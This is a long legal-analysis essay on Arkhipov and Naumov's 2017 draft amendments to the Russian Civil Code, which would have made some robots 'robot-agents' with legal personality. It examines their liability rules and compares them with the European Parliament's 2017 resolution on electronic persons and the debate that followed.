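# Arkhipov and Naumov's 2017 paper on autonomous devices and the first draft Russian law on robotics

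## Why two lawyers drafted a Russian robotics law in 2016

The Grishin law is the usual name for draft amendments to the Russian Civil Code that deal with robots. Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, lawyers at the international firm Dentons, wrote the draft in December 2016 for Grishin Robotics, an investment company founded by the internet entrepreneur Dmitry Grishin. The draft, which Russia never enacted, would have let certain robots own property and make contracts in their own name. Arkhipov and Naumov (2017) argued in *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context* that Russia needed dedicated legislation on robotics, and printed the full draft as a basis for debate.

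Arkhipov and Naumov both practised law at Dentons and taught at St Petersburg State University. Arkhipov was counsel at Dentons, where he worked from 2014 to 2023 according to *Vladislav Arkhipov*, a profile on the website of Denuo, his present firm. He taught the theory and history of law, and has chaired the university's department of legal theory since 2019. Naumov was a partner and headed Dentons' Russian practice in intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications. He also researched information law at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Their paper appeared in SPIIRAS Proceedings, an informatics journal.

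The firm had already proposed rules for other technologies that hardly anyone yet regulated. In a press release about its robotics work, Dentons (2017) listed earlier proposals on the Internet of Things, 3D printing and virtual worlds. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, in *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics*, report that the client, Grishin, wanted to equate robots with animals and with companies. He explained that artificial intelligence has no emotions but can act independently, like an animal, and that a robot resembles a company in being a "special legal design". Under civil law, the comparison with companies is the more radical of the two.

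### Persons, things and dangerous things

Civil law distinguishes persons, who hold rights and bear duties, from things, which persons own. A car's owner can owe money, but the car cannot. Lawyers call the capacity to hold rights and bear duties in one's own name legal personality. Human beings have it, and so do companies. A company can buy a building, sign a lease and go bankrupt, usually without its creditors being able to claim the shareholders' homes. Animals lack legal personality even though they act independently, and Russian law applies the rules on property to them.

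Arkhipov and Naumov say that they had the fiction theory of legal entities in view when they drafted the law. On this theory, a legal entity is something the legal order creates, so a company can be one without having a mind. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018), in *Can a robot be a subject of law?*, trace the idea to the Roman word *persona*, which meant an actor's mask before it meant a legal person. A Roman slave was a human being but not a *persona*. The German jurist Bernhard Windscheid was willing to grant legal personality to an inheritance that no heir had yet taken up. If the law creates legal personality, then whether to grant it to a robot depends on whether doing so is useful, regardless of the robot's inner life.

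The other idea is the "source of increased danger", a category in Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code that covers hazardous activities and things such as cars. Ordinarily a person who injures someone pays only if he was at fault, but the possessor of such a source, meaning whoever lawfully uses it, whether as owner or under a lease, must pay even if he did nothing wrong. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis note that Russia was among the first countries to adopt such a rule, in its Civil Code of 1922. They connect it with Elon Musk's remark that a carmaker should not be liable for every crash of a self-driving car, any more than a lift manufacturer should be for every stuck lift. As they read him, he meant that the owner of the dangerous thing should pay. Under the Russian rule, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could have sued its possessor well before anybody drafted a law on robots.

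### The case for a dedicated law

Russia had few rules written specifically for robots. Arkhipov and Naumov mention amendments to the Air Code, which dealt with drones, and industrial standards such as GOST R ISO 8373-2014, which took effect on 1 January 2016 and defines terms for robots and robotic devices. A terminology standard like this doesn't establish who is liable when a robot injures someone.

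Arkhipov and Naumov argue for going further because technology develops exponentially, while a new branch of legislation needs slow, deliberate work and long discussion among several disciplines. The time available to do the job well therefore keeps shrinking, they write, and a state that waits until it feels the need will have to legislate in a hurry. They add that states usually do this, and were late to regulate cars and aviation. The internet was the latest case. Russians had used it en masse for more than fifteen years, and the rules then being made at great speed looked to Arkhipov and Naumov like patches rather than a balanced system.

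In 2015 a robotic arm killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and a Tesla on Autopilot later crashed and killed its driver. Arkhipov and Naumov set these deaths beside two successes, the da Vinci surgical robot and a Tesla that they say crossed the United States on autopilot in 2015. Their source for the Tesla trip is a news item whose headline is about making it free of charge. They argue that fatal accidents, along with inertia, make governments sceptical of robots, and that sceptical governments neglect research on how to regulate them. They call this a serious mistake and warn that it will be too late to regulate anything once the question of liability for robots arises on a mass scale.

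That last claim is too strong, because the history Arkhipov and Naumov recount shows that cars and aircraft did eventually get their own law. They can fairly say that late law tends to be worse, but their only example is the internet, and they don't name a single patch to internet law that did damage.

Arkhipov and Naumov offer two signs that a legislature should start regulating. One is that the relationships in question could become a mass phenomenon, and the other is that autonomous devices are leaving the narrow, specialised settings where people have used them so far. They explain the second sign by comparing these devices to programmable machine tools. The most complex machine tools hardly differ in principle from robots, but they are used in production, an area that is closed off both legally and physically. The factory's walls and rules therefore control much of what a robotics statute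 would otherwise have to control. The need for regulation becomes much sharper when similar devices are used everywhere else.

This is the best part of the argument, because it ties the need for law much more to where a machine operates and whom it meets than to how intelligent it is. It also rules out one of Arkhipov and Naumov's own examples, since the Volkswagen worker died inside a factory, the kind of closed setting they regard as manageable. The Tesla crash on a public road fits the second sign much better, though it is unclear that existing law was inadequate even there. According to the Reuters headline they cite, the driver had received numerous warnings, and courts can already consider such facts under ordinary rules on fault.

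Both deaths happened abroad, and Arkhipov and Naumov anticipate the objection that the deaths have little to do with Russia. They answer that existing law is unclear about autonomous devices everywhere, in countries with civil codes and in common-law countries alike. They consider it a matter of legal technique whether the new norms end up in a statute or in court judgments. Some uses will also require some uniformity between countries' laws, as when an unmanned vehicle carries cargo through several jurisdictions.

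Arkhipov and Naumov want the eventual legislation to combine civil, administrative and information law because a robot falls under all three at once. Civil law covers ownership, contracts and compensation for harm. Administrative law is needed for state control and safety. Information law applies because every robot contains an information system, usually connected to a network, so somebody must decide who may access it, what happens to the personal data it gathers and how to keep intruders out. A delivery robot with cameras could knock a pedestrian down and film him at the same time, which would raise questions of both civil and information law.

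The draft does much less than this. It amends only the Civil Code, a simplification that Arkhipov and Naumov say they chose deliberately for the first stage. A special act on robotics and changes to other branches of law were to follow. The paper's summary of the bill includes a classification of robots by field of use and principles on access to their information systems, but the printed text of the bill has neither.

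### What the paper takes from foreign scholars

Eight of the paper's twenty references are to foreign scholars writing in English, most of them American. Arkhipov and Naumov use this work almost only to frame problems. They cite Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen, who had asked what happens when technology is faster than the law, to support the view that law naturally lags. They take from Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) the idea that robotics combines, for the first time, the free movement of data with the capacity to do physical harm, which is a good reason for putting information law and the law of injuries in the same statute. They also cite Calo on privacy and Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, on robots and big data. Peter Asaro's work provides the idea of the robot as a quasi-agent or intermediary, a machine that takes over functions people used to perform for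 one another.

Two of the borrowings fit less well. Arkhipov and Naumov cite Calo's *Robots in American Law* for the point that scholars of robotics start from an advantageous position, since the law had already been through the critical stage with the internet. But Calo concludes there that jurists on the whole hold poor and increasingly outdated views about robots. Arkhipov and Naumov also list Neil Richards and William Smart among writers who develop the idea of legal personality for robots. Richards and Smart instead define a robot, as quoted in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, as a "non-biological autonomous agent", a built system that displays physical and mental agency without being biologically alive. They reject outright the notion that robots are just like people, so their work gives little support to anyone who wants to give robots rights.

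The paper does not survey foreign statutes. Arkhipov and Naumov assert that existing laws around the world fail to meet the challenge of robotics and that most legal systems recognise this, but they cite no source. Calo, whom they had read, lists American state laws on driverless cars and drones from as early as 2011, though they might well have called those laws patches too. They also do not mention the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil-law rules for robotics, in the text or in the references, although they were still consulting their online sources that July.

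### Whether a law can come too early

Speed is a reason to start early, but a legislature that does so may build its law on the wrong categories. Balkin (2015) made the underlying point in *The Path of Robotics Law*, which the paper cites. Calo had proposed identifying the "essential qualities" of a new technology and then asking how law should respond to them. Balkin replied that people keep finding new uses for their tools, so the qualities that look essential keep changing. Thirty years earlier, the essence of a mobile phone might have seemed to be making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet seemed built for anonymous messages that ignored borders, but by 1999 it was clear that states could control a good deal of the traffic. A statute based on either description would have become outdated.

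Balkin also declined to draw a sharp line between robots and artificial intelligence without a body, because he expected the two to blur. Algorithms can trade securities, defame and defraud without a body. Arkhipov and Naumov cite him when reporting that some authors think the distinction will probably fade, but they do not say whether they agree. Their draft depends on the distinction, since it excludes any program that is not part of a separate physical device, such as one that trades shares on a server, however independently it acts.

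Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a broader version of the objection. In his view, the general law of injury, contract and fraud can deal with most new technology, and legislators who act early choose answers before the questions are clear. Premature rules can lock in early designs, and established companies tend to shape them. Article 1079 is fairly good evidence for his view, because a rule from 1922 can cover a self-driving car without being reworded. His preferred remedy suits Russia less well, because he relies on common-law judges to adapt the law case by case, and Russian courts work from a code. A robotics investor did pay for this draft, but it makes developers and manufacturers liable without fault in some cases, which the industry would not be expected to want.

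General law does leave one gap that a new statute could fill, since rules about dangerous things cannot settle whether a robot may itself be a party to a contract. The draft is at its most original on this question, but by Arkhipov and Naumov's own account it is also the one that could best have waited, because they think it quite likely that the legal personality of robots was not yet a pressing matter in practice. They defend the subject mainly as theory developed ahead of need, though they allow that parts of it might already have some application.

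Arkhipov and Naumov answer the charge of haste by saying that they were not proposing to legislate yet. They write that the text is an attempt to formulate a starting point for scholarly and practical discussion, and that they do not claim it is fit for direct use in lawmaking. I see no reason to doubt them.

The draft binds nobody, so it cannot lock in a design, which answers most of the objection to drafting a law this early. Jotwell's reviewer even counts being "premature" as a virtue in legal advice. Still, a debate that opens with a finished text about robot-agents, the draft's name for robots with legal personality, is likely to stay on robot-agents. Arkhipov and Naumov's conclusion is also bolder than their disclaimer. In it they suggest that the initiative could become the basis of Russian rule-making on robotics, and they sketch a four-stage programme for it. Later writers have treated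 the text as a serious candidate for enactment. *Aspectos éticos y legales del uso de la inteligencia artificial en Rusia*, a comparative study of Russia, the European Union and the United States, calls it the "Grishin law" and says it could have been the most courageous in the world.

The client was a private company, and Arkhipov and Naumov expressly denied that the draft was ready to enact. The trade magazine The Lawyer Mag nevertheless reported, in *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*, that a law firm had helped a government to draft regulations and that the Russian government aimed to enact them early the next year (2017). In the same article, the magazine also reported that the document was primarily meant to start a discussion and had gone to scientific and academic institutions for comment, which matches the accounts given by Dentons and by Gadzhiev and Voinikanis. When the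 paper appeared in late 2017, Arkhipov and Naumov were still revising the amendments and working on a separate federal law to go with them.

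## What the draft law says about robots and robot-agents

The draft printed in Arkhipov and Naumov's paper is only about four pages long. It adds a Chapter 5.1 on robot-agents to the Civil Code (Articles 127.1 to 127.8), a short Article 138 on robots in general, and a new paragraph to Article 1079, the rule on sources of increased danger. A final article sets temporary rules until parliament passes a separate federal law on robotics.

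The draft would place robot-agents after Article 127 of the Civil Code of the Russian Federation, the last article on persons, so they would follow citizens, companies and the state. It would also use Article 138, which had been vacant since the start of 2008 and comes directly after the article on animals, in the part of the code on things and other objects of rights. Robot-agents would therefore appear in the code as both persons and things, which causes most of the draft's difficulties.

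### What counts as a robot

Article 3 defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its actions and assess their consequences, using information from its surroundings and without full human control. The draft does not define autonomy, and it uses the word "autonomous" only once, without explanation, in the clause on software. How autonomous a robot must be therefore depends on the phrase "without full control", which suggests that a machine can be a robot even while a person partly controls it.

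A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans its route fits the definition fairly well, since nobody steers it. A cheaper one that turns round when it bumps into a chair is harder to classify. It responds to its surroundings, but it probably doesn't assess consequences, and the draft sets no threshold for such assessment.

A drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight does not meet the definition, because the pilot determines what it does. But some of these drones can also fly home by themselves when they lose the signal. Such a drone is a robot even when a pilot steers the whole flight if the definition depends on what a device is able to do, but not if "without full control" describes the actual flight.

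A self-driving car easily meets the draft law's definition of a robot. A car that steers itself while the driver watches the road probably does too, because the driver doesn't have full control.

A software agent can meet every part of the definition except the requirement that it be a "device". Article 3(2) expressly excludes such programs unless they are part of the information system of a separate device meant at least partly to act physically in autonomous mode. The draft therefore leaves out today's purchasing agents. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Dots, a ChatGPT feature that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it access. A Dot that ordered groceries would fall outside the draft, but a robot that placed the same order and carried the bags home could be a party to the contract.

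Requiring a body makes sense for rules on physical injury, but it is odd for the capacity to make contracts, since buying something doesn't take a body. The user of a purchasing program would presumably still be the buyer. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis find that approach in the official commentary on a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in contracts, which attributes a computer's operations to the person or company on whose behalf it runs.

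The exclusion is also hard to apply to a robot whose decisions come from a remote server. The program on the server might be part of the robot's information system or a separate program that sends the robot instructions. Arkhipov and Naumov list remote and distributed information systems among the bill's subjects, but no article deals with them.

The draft changes little for robots that are not robot-agents. Article 138 applies the general rules on property to them unless a law provides otherwise, as Article 137 does for animals. Article 137 also forbids cruelty to animals, whereas Article 138 forbids anyone to build into a civilian robot functions knowingly designed to harm people or break Russian law. This ban covers only deliberate design, so it would not stop a manufacturer from carelessly making a delivery robot too fast for the pavement. It does not cover military robots and carries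 no penalty of its own.

### How a robot becomes a robot-agent

A robot-agent is a robot meant for civil transactions, both by its owner's decision and by its design. Under Article 127.1 it has separate property, meets its obligations out of that property, and can acquire rights and bear duties in its own name. This wording follows the code's definition of a legal entity in Article 48 almost word for word. Unlike a company, which can always sue and be sued, a robot-agent could take part in civil proceedings only in cases laid down by law.

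To create a robot-agent, the manufacturer enters the model in a state register, and the owner of a particular unit then publicly declares that it is starting to operate as a robot-agent. Registration is voluntary, and the chapter on robot-agents does not apply to unregistered models. Until both steps are complete, the robot's acts count as those of its possessor.

Registering models spares the state from tracking every robot, but it does little to help the people who deal with them. A seller who looks up the model learns only that robots of this kind may be robot-agents. To find out whether a particular robot is one, the seller needs the owner's declaration, and the draft leaves the requirements for that declaration to later legislation. The draft also doesn't require anyone to publish how much property the robot has.

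The state can also remove a model from the register. From then on, the owner is liable to third parties for the robot's acts, subject to his contract with the possessor and to other laws. A removal would affect every owner of that model at once, perhaps because of a defect none of them caused. It is unclear whether they would also take over debts their robots had already incurred.

### How a robot-agent would do business

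Robot-agents could do business only in the kinds of activity that an authorised state body permits, so without a list of permitted activities they could do none. That body would be the Russian government until the federal law on robotics is in place. Under Article 127.6, it could also restrict robot-agents within a permitted activity and impose further requirements on them, their owners and their possessors.

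Within these limits, a robot-agent can act on its own behalf or represent its owner or possessor. Under Article 127.4, a person who authorizes a robot-agent to represent them must declare this publicly and record it in the robot's information system with an electronic signature. They must also let everyone who contracts with the robot find out beforehand what it is authorized to do. If the declaration and the record are missing, the robot-agent is treated as acting on its own behalf.

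That default gives owners an incentive to neglect the formalities. An owner whose robot properly represents him is bound by the contract and owes the full price. If he skips the formalities, the robot becomes the buyer, and the seller can recover the price mainly from the robot's own property. A better rule would make the careless owner a party to the contract in place of the robot.

Article 127.5 gives control of a robot to its immediate possessor unless his contract with the owner provides otherwise. He exercises control by changing the parameters of the robot's programs, databases or information system. The rules on a company's highest governing body, which in Russia is the general meeting of shareholders, may apply to him by analogy. The draft therefore compares the possessor to the shareholders rather than to a director.

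This analogy is narrower than the one in published summaries of the bill. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, as well as The Lawyer Mag, write that company law in general could apply by analogy to dealings with robot-agents. The text in the 2017 paper has no such clause, and the summaries may reflect an earlier version. A general clause would have let courts borrow company rules on subjects that the draft leaves out, such as insolvency.

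The draft law's definition of control does not include changing what the robot can do, and owners and possessors may not alter the registered model. If they do, they must keep the robot out of operation until the register reflects the change. This rule works well enough for a machine with a speed setting and a fixed program, but badly for a robot that runs on a neural network, because engineers change what a network can do by changing its parameters.

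Under Article 127.7, a robot-agent looks after its own interests in business as far as its design allows, but it must have an emergency function that reports a legal conflict it cannot resolve. The other party must be able to use this function too. Doing so suspends the dealings until the last human or corporate owner or possessor steps in. The draft sets no deadline for this, so a customer who used the function might wait indefinitely. A customer who used it without good reason would have to pay for the losses he caused, which may well deter customers who are unsure of their rights. Only the robot's owner, not a business that leases it and uses it every day, can represent it in court and before the police and other bodies that require a human being.

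Article 127.8 allows for self-regulatory organisations if later federal legislation provides for them. These organisations could write industry standards and codes of conduct that bind owners, possessors and robot-agents. Changing a robot's software could make it comply with a new rule.

Article 127.2 lets a robot-agent possess another robot-agent. Its definition of a possessor closely matches the Supreme Court's 2010 guidance on Article 1079, but adds "another robot-agent" to the guidance's list of legal entities and citizens. Contracts between owners and possessors must be in writing, and the parties must register them with the state. If doubts about who owns or possesses a robot-agent cannot be resolved, even because of a technical fault, the draft law treats the last person or company whose status was beyond doubt as the owner or possessor.

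### Who pays when something goes wrong

Article 127.3 has four rules on liability:

- The owner and the possessor answer for the robot-agent's acts within the limits of the property that they own and have handed over for it to possess or use.
- Where liability stems from the robot-agent's nature as property, for instance when a hazardous activity causes harm, the possessor answers under Article 1079.
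- In all these cases the owner or possessor escapes liability by proving that the grounds for it arose from the acts of whoever developed, produced or maintained the robot.
- Unless a law provides otherwise, that developer, producer or maintainer is liable regardless of fault.

Article 1079 itself does not cap liability. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation (2024) restated its rule that an owner is liable unless he proves that he lawfully passed possession to someone else. In that case, a father had given his son written authority to drive his car, and the son, who had no insurance, caused a crash that damaged another man's car. The lower courts ordered the father to pay, but the Supreme Court sent the case back because the written authority was a lawful basis for the son's possession. The possessor can avoid liability by proving force majeure or the victim's intent, and a court may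 also reduce or waive his liability on certain other grounds.

The draft extends Article 1079 to any robot whose design or settings make it more likely to cause harm because a human cannot fully control it. Robot-agents count as property for this purpose, except that a robot-agent that possesses another robot-agent is itself liable without fault. Article 1079 does not apply when robot-agents act as persons and make deals in their own name.

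An invented example shows how the rules combine. A company owns a delivery robot-agent and leases it to a restaurant, which makes the restaurant the possessor. The robot has 300,000 roubles of separate property. It buys equipment for 500,000 roubles and fails to pay. Later it knocks down a pedestrian, causing the pedestrian losses of 1,000,000 roubles.

| What happened | Who pays | How much (roubles) |
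|---|---|---|
| The robot bought the equipment in its own name | The robot-agent | 300,000, perhaps somewhat more |
| The robot bought it as a properly declared representative | Whichever of the company and the restaurant it represented | 500,000 |
| The robot is a source of increased danger and injures the pedestrian | The restaurant | 1,000,000 |
| The robot injures the pedestrian but is not such a source | Probably the company and the restaurant, within the cap | From nothing to about 300,000 |
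| The developer, producer or maintainer caused the default or the injury | That firm | No stated limit |

The seller's loss depends on whether the robot's separate property and the property others hand over to it are the same fund. If the 300,000 roubles include everything the company and the restaurant have provided, the seller loses 200,000. If the robot instead owns 300,000 roubles itself and also uses a charging station worth 150,000 that still belongs to the company, the seller could also claim the value of the station and would lose only 50,000.

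The wording suggests two funds, since Article 127.1 refers to the robot's property and Article 127.3 to property that the owner and possessor own. A single fund is also possible, as with state enterprises, which under the Civil Code trade with assets that the state still owns. The state is not normally liable for the debts of an ordinary state enterprise, but it must cover the shortfall of a "treasury enterprise", a type under closer state control. Arkhipov and Naumov could have adopted either model and named it.

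It is also doubtful that the seller could take the robot itself, because the company owns the robot and cannot make it part of the robot's own separate property. A robot worth several million roubles could therefore default on a small debt and keep working for its owner. The draft sets no minimum for the separate property, although the government could impose one through its power to add requirements.

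On a literal reading of the draft law, the seller recovers more if the robot is defective. If the company and the restaurant prove that a software error caused the default, the developer is liable without fault, and the cap does not apply to him because it protects only owners and possessors. The seller then recovers the full 500,000 roubles, 200,000 more than if the robot had worked properly and run out of money.

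The pedestrian's claim depends on whether the robot is a source of increased danger. If it is, the restaurant pays everything, and the company pays nothing once it proves the lease. If the robot is too slow and light to qualify, the capped rule probably applies, and the seller may already have emptied the fund. The pedestrian could fall back on the ordinary fault rule in Article 1064, under which whoever caused the harm must prove that he was not at fault. But once a robot-agent is a person, it is unclear whether the restaurant or the robot caused the harm.

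Even if the robot is plainly dangerous, Article 1079 might not cover the pedestrian's claim if the robot was carrying out a contract of its own when it hit him. Under the draft, the article would not apply to "cases" in which robot-agents make deals in their own name. The sensible reading limits this exception to claims by the other party to the deal, but the restaurant could argue that it also covers the pedestrian's claim.

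The restaurant could also blame the developer, a defence that the present Article 1079 does not offer. The pedestrian would then have to pursue the developer, possibly a foreign firm, though he would not have to prove fault. The draft has no rule for dividing liability among separate firms that designed, built and serviced the robot.

The most serious gap comes from letting robots possess robots. Suppose the restaurant, with the company's consent, sublets the delivery robot to a second robot-agent that has 50,000 roubles. The second robot is now the possessor and is liable without fault, but it pays out of its own property. The pedestrian gets 50,000 roubles, plus at most whatever the second robot's owner and possessor have handed over to it. The rule that falls back on the last human or corporate possessor doesn't help him, because a registered lease leaves no doubt about who possesses the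 robot. An enacted version would need to make a human or a company liable for hazards at the end of every such chain.

### What the printed text leaves out

The draft law's test for danger is very close to its definition of a robot. A robot acts without full human control, and it is a source of increased danger if the impossibility of full human control makes harm more likely. Few lawyers would put a robot vacuum cleaner in the same legal category as explosives, but to exclude it, a court would have to decide how much more likely the harm must be, and compared with what. If the comparison is with a human doing the same job, a good self-driving car may reduce the danger.

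The car would fall under Article 1079 anyway because it is a vehicle. The new test would therefore matter mostly for small, slow machines such as pavement delivery robots, and it gives the least guidance on those.

The printed text lacks the classes of robots and the rules on access to their information systems. It also has no articles on sellers' rights and duties or on how far the law on personal data applies, though Arkhipov and Naumov list both among the bill's contents. In their conclusion, they leave the classification of robots and the detailed duties to the future federal law, so the list probably describes the whole package they were working on.

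The printed articles depend on that law for almost every practical step. It was to settle how the register works, what an owner's declaration must contain, and when a robot-agent's legal capacity ends. In the meantime, Article 3 only defines a robot, excludes software and names the government as the authorised body. If parliament had enacted this text alone, manufacturers would have had a right to register their models but no procedure for doing so.

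## The European Parliament's resolution and the dispute over robots as legal persons

Two months after Arkhipov and Naumov wrote their draft, the European Parliament took up the same question. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, its resolution of 16 February 2017, asked the European Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions that robots would raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not have to agree, so the resolution, like the Grishin law, did not change existing law. But it put robots as legal persons on the agenda of an elected parliament, and Russian writers soon began to discuss the two texts together.

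### What Parliament asked for

Parliament was mainly worried about robots that learn. Such a robot may injure someone in a way that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, and Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would then fail to identify who must pay. That conclusion is too broad. Parliament itself acknowledged that makers, owners and users could be strictly liable, which means that a person must pay because of his role, even if he was not at fault and could not have foreseen the injury. Under Russia's Article 1079, that person is the possessor. Parliament had a better point about the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which required a victim to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If a robot learned dangerous behavior after it left the factory, it might be impossible to prove a defect.

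Parliament described two models of liability and left the Commission to evaluate which to use. Under strict liability, a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot would need to prove only that he suffered damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under the "risk management approach", a court would look for the person who was able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, rather than whoever had been careless. That might be the developer, who could have limited the robot's speed, or the operator who sent it down a crowded street. Strict liability is probably easier for the pedestrian, who would not have to work out which of several firms controlled the risk.

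Parliament also held that, "at least at the present stage", a human must be responsible, not a robot. Once the people ultimately responsible were identified, their liability should depend on the instructions they had given the robot and on how autonomous it was. The more a robot could learn, and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" six options, the last of which was electronic persons. The other five concern compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability and a register. Under the last option, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they caused. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on trainers, under which more autonomy means more human responsibility. An electronic person would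 take over responsibility because it was so autonomous, and Parliament did not explain where one principle should give way to the other. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis report that Parliament thought the new status advisable in the long term, but Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the idea.

### Two different kinds of robot person

The Grishin law set a much lower threshold for robot-agents, requiring no particular sophistication beyond its loose definition of a robot. Parliament considered legal status only for the most advanced machines and gave no date for creating it. Both texts required a physical body. Parliament's list of features for a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support", while the ability to learn from experience is optional.

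The two kinds of person would also have had different purposes. An electronic person would exist mainly to pay for damage. Parliament mentioned a robot's independent dealings with third parties only as a possible further use, even though it believed that machines which choose their counterparties and negotiate terms had made the traditional rules of contract inapplicable. A robot-agent would exist to make contracts. If a dangerous one injured somebody, the case for which Parliament considered making robots persons, Arkhipov and Naumov's draft would treat it as property and hold its possessor liable.

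Parliament gave more thought to where compensation would come from. Makers, owners or users could pay into a compensation fund, and each robot would carry a registration number linking it to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. A seller dealing with a robot-agent would have had no such way to find out what the robot owned.

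Parliament also insisted that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict compensation merely because a non-human had caused the harm. Yet it was willing to consider limited liability for those who paid into a fund. These positions are consistent if the limit applies only to property damage, in which case an injured pedestrian could always claim his full loss. Under the Russian draft, the cap on what owners and possessors pay might have reduced his compensation, unless the robot was especially dangerous.

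### The objections in Brussels and the EU's change of course

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, had advised against electronic persons in *European civil law rules in robotics* (2016), a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Out-Law News reported that she called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" and thought its advocates had got their idea of robots from science fiction. In the passage that Gadzhiev and Voinikanis quote, she argues that legal personality would give rights and duties to a mere tool and blur the line between the living and the inert, eventually reducing humanity to the level of the machine. By their account, she also feared that robots would acquire rights to life, dignity and even a pension.

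Gadzhiev and Voinikanis find this overemotional, and answer that the law can make a robot a person only for one purpose and in certain relationships. They are right that a legal person need not have a right to a pension, since companies have owned property and gone to court for centuries without one. Anisimov is a little less sure. In *Legal personality of robots* (2026), a survey of the arguments, he points out that courts have granted companies some constitutional rights, and asks what would stop them from granting an advanced algorithm the right not to be switched off. He calls this a fantasy for now. Under the Grishin law, an owner would have had to bring such a claim against himself, because only the owner could represent a robot-agent in court.

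In the debate on 15 February 2017, Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the European Parliament, raised two objections, which Gadzhiev and Voinikanis also quote. He said that electronic personality would relieve makers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. He also said, following the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, that a human person has a spiritual existence with which no artificial intelligence can compare. This religious objection assumes that a legal person must resemble a human one, but companies are legal persons and don't resemble humans. The objection about responsibility is more serious, and Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the report, did not really answer it. She made a fair defence of the report's wording, saying that it merely asked the Commission to examine every solution under discussion, and that she was surprised to see Parliament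 refuse to debate ideas already published in books.

In March 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons, and hundreds of scientists, engineers and lawyers signed it, according to Anisimov. The letter disputed the assumption that nobody could hold people liable for "autonomous" and "self-learning" robots, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). This is a much better argument than the one about humanity's rank, because it attacks the weakest step in Parliament's reasoning.

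Parliament soon dropped the idea of a special status for robots. Anisimov reports that its 2019 resolution on industrial policy for robotics and artificial intelligence no longer mentioned such a status, and that in October 2020 Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal personality and need none, since any harm they cause can be traced to people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the suppliers and users of AI systems and has no provision on legal personality.

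The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The EU has therefore dealt with much of the problem of proof that Parliament raised in 2017 without making robots legal persons.

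### What Arkhipov and Naumov meant by a person

Arkhipov and Naumov say little about why a robot should be a legal person, beyond appealing to the fiction theory, and they thought the question might not yet be pressing. They place machines with a will of their own in the future and write that these so far belong mainly to science fiction. The draft law would therefore have given legal personality to machines that, by the paper's account, had no will.

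Arkhipov and Naumov discussed the question of will in a companion article on the theoretical foundations of robotics legislation, published in the law journal *Zakon* in 2017. Amelin, Channov and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation of Legal Personality*, report that the article treats emotions as a necessary sign of legal personality and defines them as "the ability to experience interdependent and mutually determined rights and obligations". They place it among works that reject legal personality for robots, but two pages later they cite it for the view that a robot should be responsible for its own acts.

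Uvarkin, in *Personal autonomy and the autonomy of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), reads the article as an argument for recognizing robots as legal persons. By his account, Arkhipov and Naumov argue that a robot could have the attributes of a company, because a company is a fiction too. The one new problem they see, he says, is that a company exists only as an idea, while a robot is a program built into a piece of property.

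The condition about emotions recalls Leon Petrażycki, who taught law in St Petersburg before the revolution and explained law as a kind of emotion, in which one person feels bound and feels that another is entitled. A robot-agent would hardly meet this condition, though the draft law does not require it to feel bound by its obligations. A delivery robot can record that it owes a seller 500,000 roubles, and its program can rank that debt above every other goal, but this is no reason to think the robot feels bound to pay.

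The two positions are compatible if the condition applies only to persons whose status doesn't depend on a legal fiction. A company doesn't experience its obligations either, but its directors and shareholders do. In the draft, the possessor has a role like that of the shareholders. On this reading, the robot-agent is much less novel than it looks, and there is a human being behind it except where the draft lets one robot-agent possess another.

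### The person as a mask

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis defend the fiction more thoroughly than Arkhipov and Naumov do. Gadzhiev was a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court when the article appeared. They note that Roman jurists wrote of wearing or bearing a *persona*, or mask, but never of being one, and that later courts have granted legal personality in some unlikely cases. In India a Hindu idol can own property and sue through a human guardian, but an ascetic who has renounced the world loses his legal personality while still alive. Some countries treated ships as legal persons in the early twentieth century. The American jurist Bryant Smith explained in 1928 that this gave the law a useful hold on the ship's owner without changing the ship's behaviour.

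If legal personality is a mask, whether to give it to robots becomes a question of costs and benefits. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis borrow this approach from the American judge Richard Posner, who had proposed it for animals. They see a better distribution of liability as the benefit. They imagine a self-learning drone that injures its owner or a bystander. If the software was defective, the manufacturer should pay, and if the owner trained the drone badly, the owner should. But a drone that learns is never fully predictable, so there may be no clear link between the injury and what either did. The drone could then pay out of money set aside for it, perhaps through insurance. They concede that if a robot cannot pay, the need to make it a person becomes doubtful.

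Gadzhiev and Voinikanis never make that calculation, though, and the example doesn't help them much. If the drone counts as a source of increased danger, Article 1079 already makes its possessor pay the bystander. They also mention two other solutions, compulsory insurance and a rule that a principal is always liable for his agent. Either could compensate the bystander without creating a new kind of legal person. To pass their own test, legal personality would have to do something that these solutions cannot. The only such benefit they offer comes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who suggest that holding artificial agents liable would make the way people talk about them more coherent and strengthen the social role of law.

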